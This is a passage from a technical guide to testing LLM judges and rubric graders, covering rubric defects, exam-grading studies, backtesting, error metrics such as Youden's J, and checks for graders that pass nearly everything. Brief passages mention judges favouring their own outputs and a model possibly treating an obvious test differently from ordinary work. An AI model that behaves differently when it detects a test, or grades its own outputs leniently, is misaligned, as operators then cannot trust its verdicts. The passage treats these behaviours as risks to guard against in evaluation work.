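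Judges also tend to agree with people more on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 rubric verdicts. All three agreed with the labels more when verdicts had two levels instead of three, so the benchmark adopted two. Nagl points out that part of the gain is artificial, because merging two categories hides any disagreement between them. That matters less if the operator only needs a pass or a fail.

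### Common defects in rubrics

Aich and colleagues had experts criticise 85 rubrics and sorted the complaints into nine defects. Subjective language is one. Most of the others are easy to recognise from an example:

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| No way to check the answer | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices, without the totals |
| Several requirements in one | "Clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging" |
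| Missing requirement | The task asks for a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Wrong or needless requirement | Five academic citations in a haiku |
| Easy to game | Points for at least ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Same thing counted repeatedly | "Clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Wrong weights | Five points for a memo's filename, one for its recommendation |

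Bad weights can let seriously flawed work pass even if every criterion is sound. If the six criteria for the summary had equal weights and the pass mark were 80%, a summary that left out the main result would score 5/6, or 83%, and pass. Aich and colleagues measure this risk with the largest share of the marks that a response can keep after failing one essential criterion. When all the weights are positive, this is:

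share kept = 1 − (smallest essential weight / total weight)

The measure averaged 0.95 across 60 rubrics written by human experts. Long rubrics naturally score high on it because each criterion is worth little. Making essential criteria compulsory solves this, since extra marks elsewhere can no longer make up for failing one.

The study also found that 10 of the 48 rubrics it could score gave more weight to less essential criteria. The "expert panel" that decided what was essential consisted of five personas simulated by a language model. Five votes per criterion give only a rough ranking, so some of the ten may be false alarms.

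Aich and colleagues tested whether a language model could find these defects. They planted eight of the nine in the 60 rubrics, one kind at a time, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect in each. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. When the planted defect was a missing means of checking the answer, it named the defect in none of 60 cases. A statistical classifier was 75% accurate on the planted defects, but it compared each rubric with its undamaged original, which an operator won't normally have.

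### Lin's experiment with exam questions

A missing answer key is an especially damaging defect. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) took 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams, covering eight subjects. Ten called for short answers, ten for essays and four for drawings, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a rubric for each question from the published exam documents. Each rubric included an official answer and criteria with defined levels where the exam board had published them.

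Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. Lin added an empty sheet and a reference sheet with the official answers to mark the bottom and top of the scale. The same six combinations of model and effort then graded all eight sheets three times each, giving 6 × 8 × 3 × 24 = 3,456 verdicts.

The empty sheet scored zero in all 432 of its gradings. The reference sheet averaged 99.0% of full marks on the 16 questions that had an official answer. Both checks are easy to pass, particularly the second, because the judge's prompt included the same official answer.

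With the full rubric, the choice of judge made almost no difference to the scores. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Raising a judge's reasoning effort changed the average score it gave by at most 0.006 of full marks. Six judges that cost more gave nearly the same scores.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for the 12 questions with the most detailed marking guidance and had the six judges grade everything again. In the table below, reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The last column gives the spread between the six models' answers as a share of the spread under the full rubric, taking the median over the five questions on which the answers clearly differed.

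| What the judges had | Reliability | Change in average score | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less able to separate the answers. The size of the loss depended on whether a judge could work out the answer itself. A maths question and one civics question kept their full spread of scores, but questions that needed the official answer kept only 30–36% of theirs. Reasoning effort also began to matter, since a judge without the official answer has to solve the problem before marking it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) similarly found that scores bunch near the top of the scale when judges have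 no reference.

The experiment has important limits. No human marked the answers, so a reliability of 0.888 means only that the judges agreed with one another, and they could all have been wrong. The six judges were two models at different settings. All the questions came from one country's exams, and the comparison of rubrics used 12 of them, graded once under each condition. Three of the 12 were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria alone left the judges with nothing to grade them against. The answers were also mostly good, with the best sheet averaging 0.934, so there were few bad answers for the judges to miss.

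The six models' essays scored within 0.04 of each other under every condition, whether the judges had a rubric with 26 levels or no guidance at all. Either the essays were about equally good or the judges could not tell them apart, and without human marks there is no way to know which.

### Agreement with human markers

Huynh and colleagues did have human marks, and their results suggest that judges can tell essays apart when the quality varies enough. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B mark three sets of school essays and used Kendall's τ to measure agreement with the human marks. Kendall's τ is 1 when two markers rank everything in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Agreement reached 0.695 for GPT-4o's overall marks on one set.

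Marked examples helped GPT-4o in particular. When the researchers added background information and three example essays (one high, one medium and one low), its agreement with people on word choice in one set rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's fell from 0.547 to 0.507 on the same task. Cutting the original 10–18 examples to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two sets and raised it on the third. In the two sets where agreement fell, the examples came with explanations of their scores, which may have been more useful than the scores. So an operator who adds an anchor essay should probably explain its mark.

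In the same study, GPT-4o was less lenient when it answered each yes-or-no question about a response in a separate call. When it answered the whole list in one call, it leaned heavily towards "yes", and its agreement with people was only 0.167. With separate calls, agreement rose to 0.464. Separate calls cost more, but the single-call answers agreed with people too weakly to be of much use.

Short examples inside a criterion also help. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding a few in brackets raised agreement with people by 3–4% for yes-or-no verdicts. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement by 15–20%, probably because the extra text changed their meaning. Lin, by contrast, found that detailed criteria added nothing. One likely reason for the difference is that the official answer to a short exam question already contains most of what a marker needs, whereas a research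 report or an essay has no official answer.

The legal studies in Nagl's review partly support Lin. Several open models graded German criminal-law answers without a sample solution or rubric, and their marks were almost unrelated to the human ones. A judge given a reference solution and only general criteria did much better, and its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average mark from three human markers.

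But in another German study, a grading scheme improved GPT-5's agreement with human markers more than a sample solution did, and providing both worked best. A legal solution can run to many pages without showing which steps earn points, so it makes sense that a scheme would add more here than in Lin's exams. The result is fragile, though, because the study used only 87 scripts and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree with the markers less.

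A Polish study in the same review shows that an LLM judge with both kinds of anchor can still pass very poor work. The judge had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave three AI-written legal judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them between 8 and 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A list of errors that mean automatic failure might have prevented this, but nobody tested it.

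Revising a rubric can also make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with human experts. Han and Kim had five judges grade the same work, found the criteria on which they disagreed most, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to clarify those criteria. Where possible, they attached passing and failing examples on which all five judges had agreed. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither measure clearly improved.

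These edits used no human labels, so nothing steered the judges towards the reading people intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. For the same reason, anchors should come from work that people have labelled. Lin's results also need caution, because judges that all overlooked the same requirement would still look reliable.

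### When the reference is wrong, too narrow or missing

An anchor that contains a mistake can make a judge fail good work. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found many tests with faults of this kind. The judge may also ignore the anchor. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that when the reference answers to factual questions were deliberately swapped, judges often went with what they already believed. This habit is not a reliable safeguard against bad references, because it could also lead a judge to overrule a correct reference that it finds surprising. It is better to tell the judge to follow the reference and report any conflict to a person, who can correct the reference for all later answers.

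A reference can also be correct but too narrow. In one of the German legal studies, the judge and the human markers disagreed most over presentation and over results reached by reasoning that differed from the reference solution. German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued answer as wrong, so Nagl recommends crediting the argument, whatever its conclusion, and sending unexpected approaches to the examiner.

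Awarding points can be difficult even when everyone accepts an alternative solution. Suppose question A is worth four points, and question B, worth six, arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who defensibly answers no will never reach B. Marking that student out of ten is unfair, but marking out of four gives full marks for much less work. The examiner has to settle this in the rubric, because an LLM judge might otherwise handle it differently each time. Nagl found no study that had tested an LLM judge on alternative solutions to legal questions, so we don't know whether these remedies work.

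Open-ended work such as strategy memos and stories may have no reference answer, because it can be good in too many ways for one answer to cover. The operator can still write down what the task requires and collect several very different examples that experts accepted, and some they rejected. If that is too hard, comparing two pieces of work may be more reliable than scoring each one. In a study of legal work at three levels of quality, lawyers' pairwise choices closely matched the intended order (0.91), while their rubric scores barely matched it (0.15). For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.38 for pairwise choices and 0.20 for rubric scores.

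An operator could turn pairwise choices into a pass or fail by comparing each response with a fixed example that barely deserves to pass. According to Nagl, nobody has yet tested such comparisons that also include a reason for each criterion.

### Keeping anchors out of the test

If the prompt includes an example and its correct verdict, the judge only needs to recognise that example to get it right. Huynh and colleagues therefore left their example essays out of the analysis. Anchor examples should come from the tuning part of the labelled set.

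If the judge will have a reference answer to each question in ordinary use, it should have one in the test too. Otherwise, the test will measure a different judge from the one that will be used. But the reference answer should not count as one of the good examples when measuring sensitivity.

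## Backtesting a judge and choosing the measure

Once the rubric is ready, the operator can run the judge on the held-back part of the labelled set and count its errors. This is a backtest, a trial on cases whose right verdict is already known. (Here the verdicts come from expert labels. Testing a judge against later real-world outcomes needs a different design.) It has six steps:

1. Freeze everything that affects the verdicts, and keep a record of it.
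2. Write down the result the judge must reach to be accepted.
3. Score the judge alongside three trivial graders: one that always passes, one that always fails and one that flips a coin.
4. Report sensitivity and specificity separately, each with an interval.
5. Break the errors down by graded system and by type of error.
6. Repeat the test after any change.

### Freezing the judge and the acceptance rule

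A judge consists of a model, its prompt, rubric and settings, and the code that reads its output. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) also includes the template that formats the input and the software that runs the model. If any of these changes, the paper treats the result as a new judge.

Small details can make a judge unusable. In the study by Usami and colleagues, one judge, built on the model Devstral Small 2, wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in the formatting marks used for computer code. The program that read the replies accepted only bare verdicts, so it could not read about a third of them. This exceeded the 1% ceiling that Usami and colleagues had set for unreadable replies, so they reported no error rates for this judge. Stripping out the marks would have been easy, but the repaired judge would have needed its own test.

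Before sending the first of 129,770 requests to their judges, Han and Kim put the rubrics, judge settings, sample and submission order in one file and computed its digital fingerprint. The fingerprint would change if the file did, so nobody could edit the file unnoticed. They also listed and dated every later departure from the plan.

The acceptance rule should also be set in advance, because almost any result can look good enough to someone who wants to use the judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends this for the threshold for agreement with human labels. Usami and colleagues required a lower bound of at least 0.75 on how often a judge picked the better of two answers. One judge reached 0.745, and they did not certify it. They point out that this doesn't make the judge useless, but it could easily have passed under a rule written afterwards. Applying the rule to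 the lower end of the interval, as they did, is also sensible because a judge can get a high score on a small sample by luck.

### Reporting the errors

The competent judge from the earlier examples passed 810 of 900 good answers and failed 80 of 100 bad ones. Its 95% interval is about 0.88–0.92 for sensitivity and 0.71–0.87 for specificity. The standard error of J combines the two:

standard error of J = √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / good examples + specificity × (1 − specificity) / bad examples]

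This comes to 0.041, so J is 0.70 give or take 0.08. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 bad answers. If the same total number of labels were split into 500 good answers and 500 bad ones, the margin would shrink to about 0.04.

A judge with good overall accuracy can still do badly on one kind of task. Usami and colleagues gave a judge 485 pairs of answers and asked it to pick the one that a public benchmark labels as better. With a strict prompt, 80% of its verdicts were right, which met their standard. But on tasks that test whether an answer follows precise instructions, only 58 of its 154 verdicts (38%) were right. The overall result would have badly misled an operator who needed a judge for that kind of task.

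Results for each graded system matter because a judge may grade some systems more leniently than others. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own outputs and those of related models even when the criteria were objective. In the worst case, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overrate its own outputs as those of unrelated models. Hiding the systems' names removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers.

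A bias like this can give equally good systems different pass rates. Suppose two systems each give good answers 80% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of the good answers from both. If it passes 20% of one system's bad answers and 40% of the other's, their pass rates will be 76% and 80%. The labelled set therefore needs bad answers from every system the operator wants to compare.

The last step, repeating the test, also applies when the operator has changed nothing. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that companies sometimes update the models they host without announcing it. Regularly rerunning the test on the same examples would catch this. The operator should also repeat the test when the judge moves to a new kind of task. In Norman and colleagues' comparison of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a benchmark of human preferences but twentieth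 on one where answers are objectively right or wrong.

### What each measure gives a judge that passes everything

People often want a single number for choosing between judges. The table below scores the three trivial graders and the competent judge on seven common measures, using the batch of 900 good and 100 bad answers.

| Measure | Always pass | Always fail | Coin flip | Competent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
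| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| F1, "pass" as positive | 0.95 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| F1, "fail" as positive | 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

F1 with "pass" as the positive verdict favours the judge that passes everything, just as accuracy does. F1 is calculated like this:

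F1 = 2 × correct positives / (2 × correct positives + all errors)

The F1 formula leaves out correct negatives, so when "pass" is the positive verdict, a judge gets no direct credit for catching bad answers. Making "fail" the positive verdict gives the always-pass judge a zero, but the always-fail judge then scores above zero. The always-fail judge's score rises with the share of bad answers, reaching 0.67 when half are bad. Macro-F1 averages the two versions and also depends on the mix of good and bad answers.

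Cohen's kappa compares the judge's agreement with the labels to the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

All three trivial graders get a kappa of 0, as they should, but kappa also changes with the mix of good and bad answers. With the same two error rates, the competent judge would have a kappa of 0.70 on a set with equal numbers of each, 0.53 on this one, and only 0.12 if 99% of the answers were good.

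Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting it because people are used to scores between 0 and 1. However, a judge that can't tell good examples from bad ones gets 0.50, which a reader may mistake for half marks.

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main figure to report, while Collot and colleagues reject it. They have different situations in mind. Norman and colleagues mostly want to stop people from reporting raw agreement, and kappa makes sense when the labels are just another person's opinion, because it measures agreement between two raters. Collot and colleagues assume that the labels are the truth, so the judge's error rates matter more than its agreement with another rater. For a set of known good and bad examples, J is the better choice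 because it stays comparable when the proportion of good examples changes.

Norman and colleagues' main evidence against raw agreement also needs care. On one benchmark, their judges agreed with people about 85% of the time but had kappas near 0.48. Much of this gap probably arises because the agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement among three equally common labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie), but chance agreement would then be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

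### J and the difference between two systems

The main argument for J is that operators use judges to compare systems. Collot and colleagues showed that when a judge has the same error rates on two systems, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by J. A smaller difference is harder to tell from noise. With base rates of 0.90 and 0.80, a perfect judge would need about 100 answers from each system for the gap to reach two standard errors. The competent judge would need about 260, and with a J of 0 no number of answers would be enough.

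The paper gives an example from safety testing in which two judges looked for violations in 1,000 answers, 83 of which contained one. It treats "violation" as the positive class, so what it calls recall is called specificity here. The last row of the table shows a grader that never flags anything.

| Judge | Violations caught, of 83 | Clean answers flagged, of 917 | Accuracy | F1 on violations | J |
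|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 133 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| B | 47 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The grader that flags nothing has the highest accuracy. B has higher accuracy and F1 than A, but A has the higher J and would preserve more of any true difference between two systems.

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which an operator chooses among three judges, to see how often the choice of measure matters. Each judge had random error rates and graded five systems, whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of systems in the right order. The operator didn't know which judge that was and had to choose using a labelled set.

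| Measure used to choose | Found the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

These percentages probably don't carry over to real judges. The simulation made every error rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so about half of its judges did worse than a coin flip, which is rare in practice. It also gave each judge the same error rates on all five systems. The ranking of the measures is more likely to carry over, since it follows from the algebra. In further runs, accuracy became a worse measure as violations became rarer in the labelled set, and adding labels beyond 1,000–2,000 helped little.

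### When one error costs more than the other

J is a good measure for comparing systems, but many judges are used to decide what happens to individual answers. In that use, a false pass may let a dangerous answer through, while a false fail may only take a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed, for medical tests, that J has a built-in cost ratio between the two kinds of error. J equals 1 minus the share of good answers that fail, minus the share of bad answers that pass. In a batch of 900 good and 100 bad answers, each false fail lowers J by 1/900 and each false pass lowers it by 1/100, so one false pass counts as much as nine false fails. The two errors count equally only when half of the answers are good.

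Smits gives an example of a test with three possible cut-offs, used on two groups of patients. The disease affects 25% of one group and 75% of the other. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally serious, the best cut-off differs between the groups, but choosing by J gives the same one for both. That choice would be right for both groups only if the relative seriousness of the two errors changed with how common the disease is, and Smits finds it hard to imagine a doctor viewing a missed cancer that way.

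If the operator can say roughly how much worse one error is, it is better to compare the total cost:

total cost = false passes × cost of a false pass + false fails × cost of a false fail

In Collot and colleagues' example, judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but flags 64 more clean answers, or four false alarms for each extra violation it catches. A is the better choice if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better if it is less than four times as bad. Choosing between them only requires knowing whether the ratio is above or below four.

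The counts in this formula should reflect the mix of answers in ordinary use, which may differ greatly from the mix in the labelled set. If only 1% of live answers contained violations, A would raise about 36 extra false alarms for each extra violation it caught, and B would look much more attractive. J would still be 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B.

### BankerVerifierBench

A large backtest from November 2026, reported in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, shows how these choices affect the results. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) at Handshake AI Research built BankerVerifierBench to test judges of AI agents that do investment banking work. They randomly picked 24 tasks from an earlier benchmark, whose tasks take a junior banker five hours on average and produce spreadsheets, slides and other documents. They collected one attempt at each of the 24 tasks, half by Gemini 2.5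 Pro and half by GLM-5.

Each task has a rubric of 67 to 128 yes-or-no criteria, making 2,464 in total. Two practising investment bankers independently marked every criterion as met or unmet and agreed on 92.1%. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected some other labels. In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria were met.

A judge that always answers "met" would therefore be 66.3% accurate. To avoid rewarding this, Dücker and colleagues used F1 with "unmet" as the positive verdict, which gives such a judge a score of zero. This reverses the usual terms, so a false positive in their table is a criterion that people marked as met and the judge marked as unmet, called a false fail here. Their false negatives are false passes.

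They compared four judges, all running on Gemini 3 Flash:

- Gandalf, their own design, is an agent that opens the files itself and decides what to check.
- Archipelago reads text extracted from the changed files.
- Agent-as-a-Judge inspects the files in a fixed series of steps.
- AutoRubric reads the log of the agent's actions but never sees the files.

The table gives the results in the terms used here. The counts are averages over three runs, and those for Archipelago are calculated from its overall error rate and its reported difference from Gandalf.

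| Judge | False passes, of 831 | False fails, of 1,633 | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | F1 on "unmet" | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 115 | 111 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | about 98 | 156 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 296 | 159 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.702 | $53.25 |
| Always "met" | 831 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
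| Always "unmet" | 0 | 1,633 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.504 | – |

AutoRubric misjudged 11.1% of the criteria, compared with 9.2% for Gandalf, and cost $80.92 per run. Agent-as-a-Judge was the weakest of the four. It rejected met criteria about as often as Archipelago did but passed three times as many unmet ones.

F1 can hide which way a judge errs. When the researchers ran Gandalf on GPT-6.1 Sol instead of Gemini 3 Flash, its F1 fell slightly, from 0.864 to 0.849, a difference that could be chance. But its false passes dropped from 115 to 22, and its false fails rose from 111 to 266. The GPT-6.1 Sol version may be better for training, since every false pass rewards the agent for work that falls short. A team that has to recheck every rejection might prefer the Gemini 3 Flash version because it produces fewer false fails.

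F1 on the "unmet" class can also be gamed in the opposite direction, since a judge that always answers "unmet" scores 0.504. The problem was worse on a second, unpublished dataset of personal assistant tasks, where 59.6% of 396 criteria were unmet and the same judge scores 0.747. Agent-as-a-Judge, running on GPT-5.4 Mini, got exactly that score. With Gemini 3 Flash, Archipelago beat Agent-as-a-Judge on F1, 0.842 to 0.827, even though it rejected half of the criteria that were met. Agent-as-a-Judge did better on J, 0.61 to 0.47.

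Gandalf's error rate varied by type of criterion. It was wrong on 4.8% of criteria that asked whether a number matched its source, but on 16.1% of those about visual presentation and 15.4% of those that involved tracing a value from one file or sheet to another. The other three judges also did badly on the last two types, with error rates from 14% to 29%.

There are a few reasons for caution. The team that built the benchmark also built Gandalf, the judge with the best results. RewardKit, a rival of similar design, matched Gandalf's F1 to within about 0.01 on four models and cost 24–44% less. The 2,464 criteria come from only 24 pieces of work, so the errors are not independent. Dücker and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculated their intervals.

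### Tests with two identical answers

Another simple way to test a pairwise judge is to show it two identical copies of an answer and allow it to declare a tie. It should declare one, because any preference must come from something other than quality, such as the order of the answers. Usami and colleagues call such a preference "dark current", after the small signal that a light sensor gives in complete darkness.

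The backtest used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. For each task, the judge saw two copies of a good answer, and separately saw the good answer next to a worse one of similar length. A neutral prompt asked which answer was better overall. A strict prompt asked the judge to choose only if one answer had a material advantage. A judge passed if the upper bound on how often it preferred one of two identical answers was at most 5%, and the lower bound on how often it picked the better answer was at least 75%.

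| Judge | Prompt | Preferences between identical answers | Picked the better answer | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 0.79 | 0.745 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

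With the strict prompt, both Qwen judges had perfect results on identical answers, but neither reliably picked the better answer when the two differed in quality. This can happen when a judge declares too many ties. A judge that declared every pair a tie, the pairwise equivalent of passing everything, would also be perfect on identical answers but would never pick the better of two different ones. With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B declared ties in 67 of its 204 verdicts on pairs of different quality, up from one with the neutral prompt.

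With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b was the best in the table at picking the better answer, but it failed the test on identical answers. It preferred one answer in 2 of 102 identical pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, above the 5% limit. The true rate may be below 5%, but 102 pairs were too few to show it.

The extra ties can be acceptable, because the strict prompt also cut Qwen2.5-32B's wrong choices from 35 to 16. If a wrong choice is more than about four times as bad as a tie, the strict prompt is better, even though it failed the test. The neutral prompt is better for an operator who needs a winner every time.

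Repeating the same question is also a weak test of a judge, for a similar reason. A pointwise judge that passes everything would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues ran each judge several times on the same pairs, and Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability they measured, 0.992. But when they showed it every pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, so the judge was consistent partly because it kept favouring the same position.

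### Choosing the best of four answers

Some operators use a judge to choose among several answers to the same prompt, which is called best-of-n selection. A judge can look good on a typical backtest and still choose poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a 0–100 scale and compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation across all the answers was 0.47, which many teams would consider acceptable.

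Landesberg then picked the answer with the highest score for each prompt and measured how much this helped:

recovery = (quality with the judge − quality with random choice) / (best possible quality − quality with random choice)

Recovery is 0% if the judge does no better than chance and 100% if it always picks the best answer. This judge's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

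The overall correlation was misleading because it mixed differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and a judge can reach a fair correlation just by scoring the answers to those prompts higher. In the reference scores, 81% of the variation was between prompts. When Landesberg compared only answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27.

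Ties made things worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons. If a judge gives the same score to four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the operator has to choose at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74.

On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 very easy pairs, which raised both figures. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Pairwise judging is worth trying here, but it may not help.

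Easy bad examples inflated the results, which can also happen with a pass/fail set. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at separating answers of similar quality.

On a sample of 500 prompts, four of five other judges also recovered less than half of the possible gain, while the fifth, GPT-5.2, recovered 69.4%. Rescaling the scores to match the reference scores more closely raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because it didn't change which answer ranked first.

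The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, and the four answers came from different models or prompts. Operators more often sample several answers from one model, and those answers are likely to be closer in quality. Landesberg tested this on 24 prompts and found a recovery of 2.2%, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. That sample is far too small to be conclusive, but it suggests the problem could be worse in ordinary use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also found that better judgements did not always lead to better results when they used judges for training or for choosing among answers.

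A pass/fail backtest can have the same flaw. If most of the bad examples come from hard tasks and most of the good ones from easy tasks, a judge can get a high J by recognising hard tasks. Including good and bad answers to the same task prevents this. If the judge will be used to choose among answers, the backtest should have it choose among similar answers and report recovery.

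## What a near-universal pass rate shows about a grader

Suppose a grader passes 980 of 1,000 answers. There are four possible explanations:

- The work is good, and the grader is right to pass it.
- The grader can tell good answers from bad ones, but its bar is so low that nearly everything clears it.
- The grader can't tell good answers from bad ones, and passes nearly all of both.
- The code around the grader is broken, so the recorded verdicts are not the ones it gave.

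The table below gives an example of each. The second grader has the same d′ (1.81) as the strict and lenient judges compared earlier, but a far lower threshold. The fourth is the competent judge (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80), but the program that processes its replies can read only about 6% of them and records the rest as passes.

| Explanation | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bad answers passed | Good answers among the 20 fails |
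|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, perfect grader | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Very low bar | 0.70 | 0.9996 | 0.07 | 280 of 300 | 0 |
| No discrimination | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 294 of 300 | 14 |
| Broken code | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.05 | about 285 of 300 | about 5 |

All four graders have a pass rate of 98%, but the first needs no remedy and the other three need different ones. The second needs a higher cut-off. The third needs a better model or more information, such as an official answer, since Lin found that judges without an official answer gave everything similar marks. The fourth needs a programmer to fix it.

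Reading the 20 rejected answers helps a little. If the grader doesn't discriminate, the answers it rejects will be about as good as the rest, so about 14 of the 20 will be good. But this check doesn't distinguish the first two graders, because nearly everything they reject is bad and they differ only in what they pass.

### The limit set by the base rate

If the operator knows roughly how much of the work is good, the pass rate becomes more informative. A grader cannot have caught more bad answers than the total number it failed. The share of answers that fail is:

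1 − pass rate = base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × specificity

The first term on the right, the false fails, cannot be negative. Dropping it and rearranging gives an upper limit:

specificity ≤ (1 − pass rate) / (1 − base rate)

With a pass rate of 0.98 and a base rate of 0.70 good answers, specificity is at most 0.02 / 0.30, or 0.067. The grader catches at most 2 of every 30 bad answers, and it catches that many only if it never fails a good one. J can't exceed this limit either, because J is never greater than specificity.

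| Base rate | Highest possible specificity at a 98% pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4% |
| 0.70 | 6.7% |
| 0.90 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 40% |
| 0.98 | 100% |

If the base rate of good answers is 0.98, a pass rate of 0.98 is consistent with a perfect grader. The pass rate minus the base rate is the minimum share of all answers that are bad but passed. If the base rate is 0.70, that minimum is 28%.

The operator can estimate the base rate by having experts read a random sample of the work. If they find that 15 of 50 answers are bad, the true share of bad answers is probably between 19% and 44%. Even at 19%, the grader could catch no more than about 10% of the bad answers, so 50 labels are enough to show that it is failing. But if the experts find only 2 bad answers, the true share could be from about 1% to 13%. The most the grader could catch is then somewhere between 15% and 100% of the bad answers,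 so the operator learns very little about it.

A grader may also pass nearly everything because somebody has already filtered the work. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications, which are precise mathematical statements of what code must do, for 500 real software issues. Its pipeline sent back any specification in which its checks found a fault, and an audit of the released set found almost no defects. An auditor that approves everything could also have produced that result. But when a strong judge ran the corresponding audit on 2,000 unchecked specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 had written in a different experiment, it rejected 63.6% of them. The rejections were also informative, because the accompanying code failed to resolve the issue in 22.3% of the rejected cases and only 2.1% of the accepted ones.

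### Slipping known bad work into the stream

The deciding test is to mix unlabelled known bad work into the normal stream of submissions and count how many pieces pass. If 30 of 30 pass, the grader's specificity is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, using the same calculation as for a judge that catches 30 of 30.

Unlike an ordinary backtest, this checks every step between the submission and the recorded verdict. A judge could do well on a labelled set and still have its fails recorded as passes in daily use. The test pieces should be unmarked because a model may treat an obvious test differently, and a human grader would probably take more care over it.

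The operator can run the test like this:

1. Choose bad pieces that match current work in format, length and subject, including both blatant failures and near-misses.
2. Add a good version of each piece.
3. Submit them by the usual route at different times, and keep a private list of which they are.
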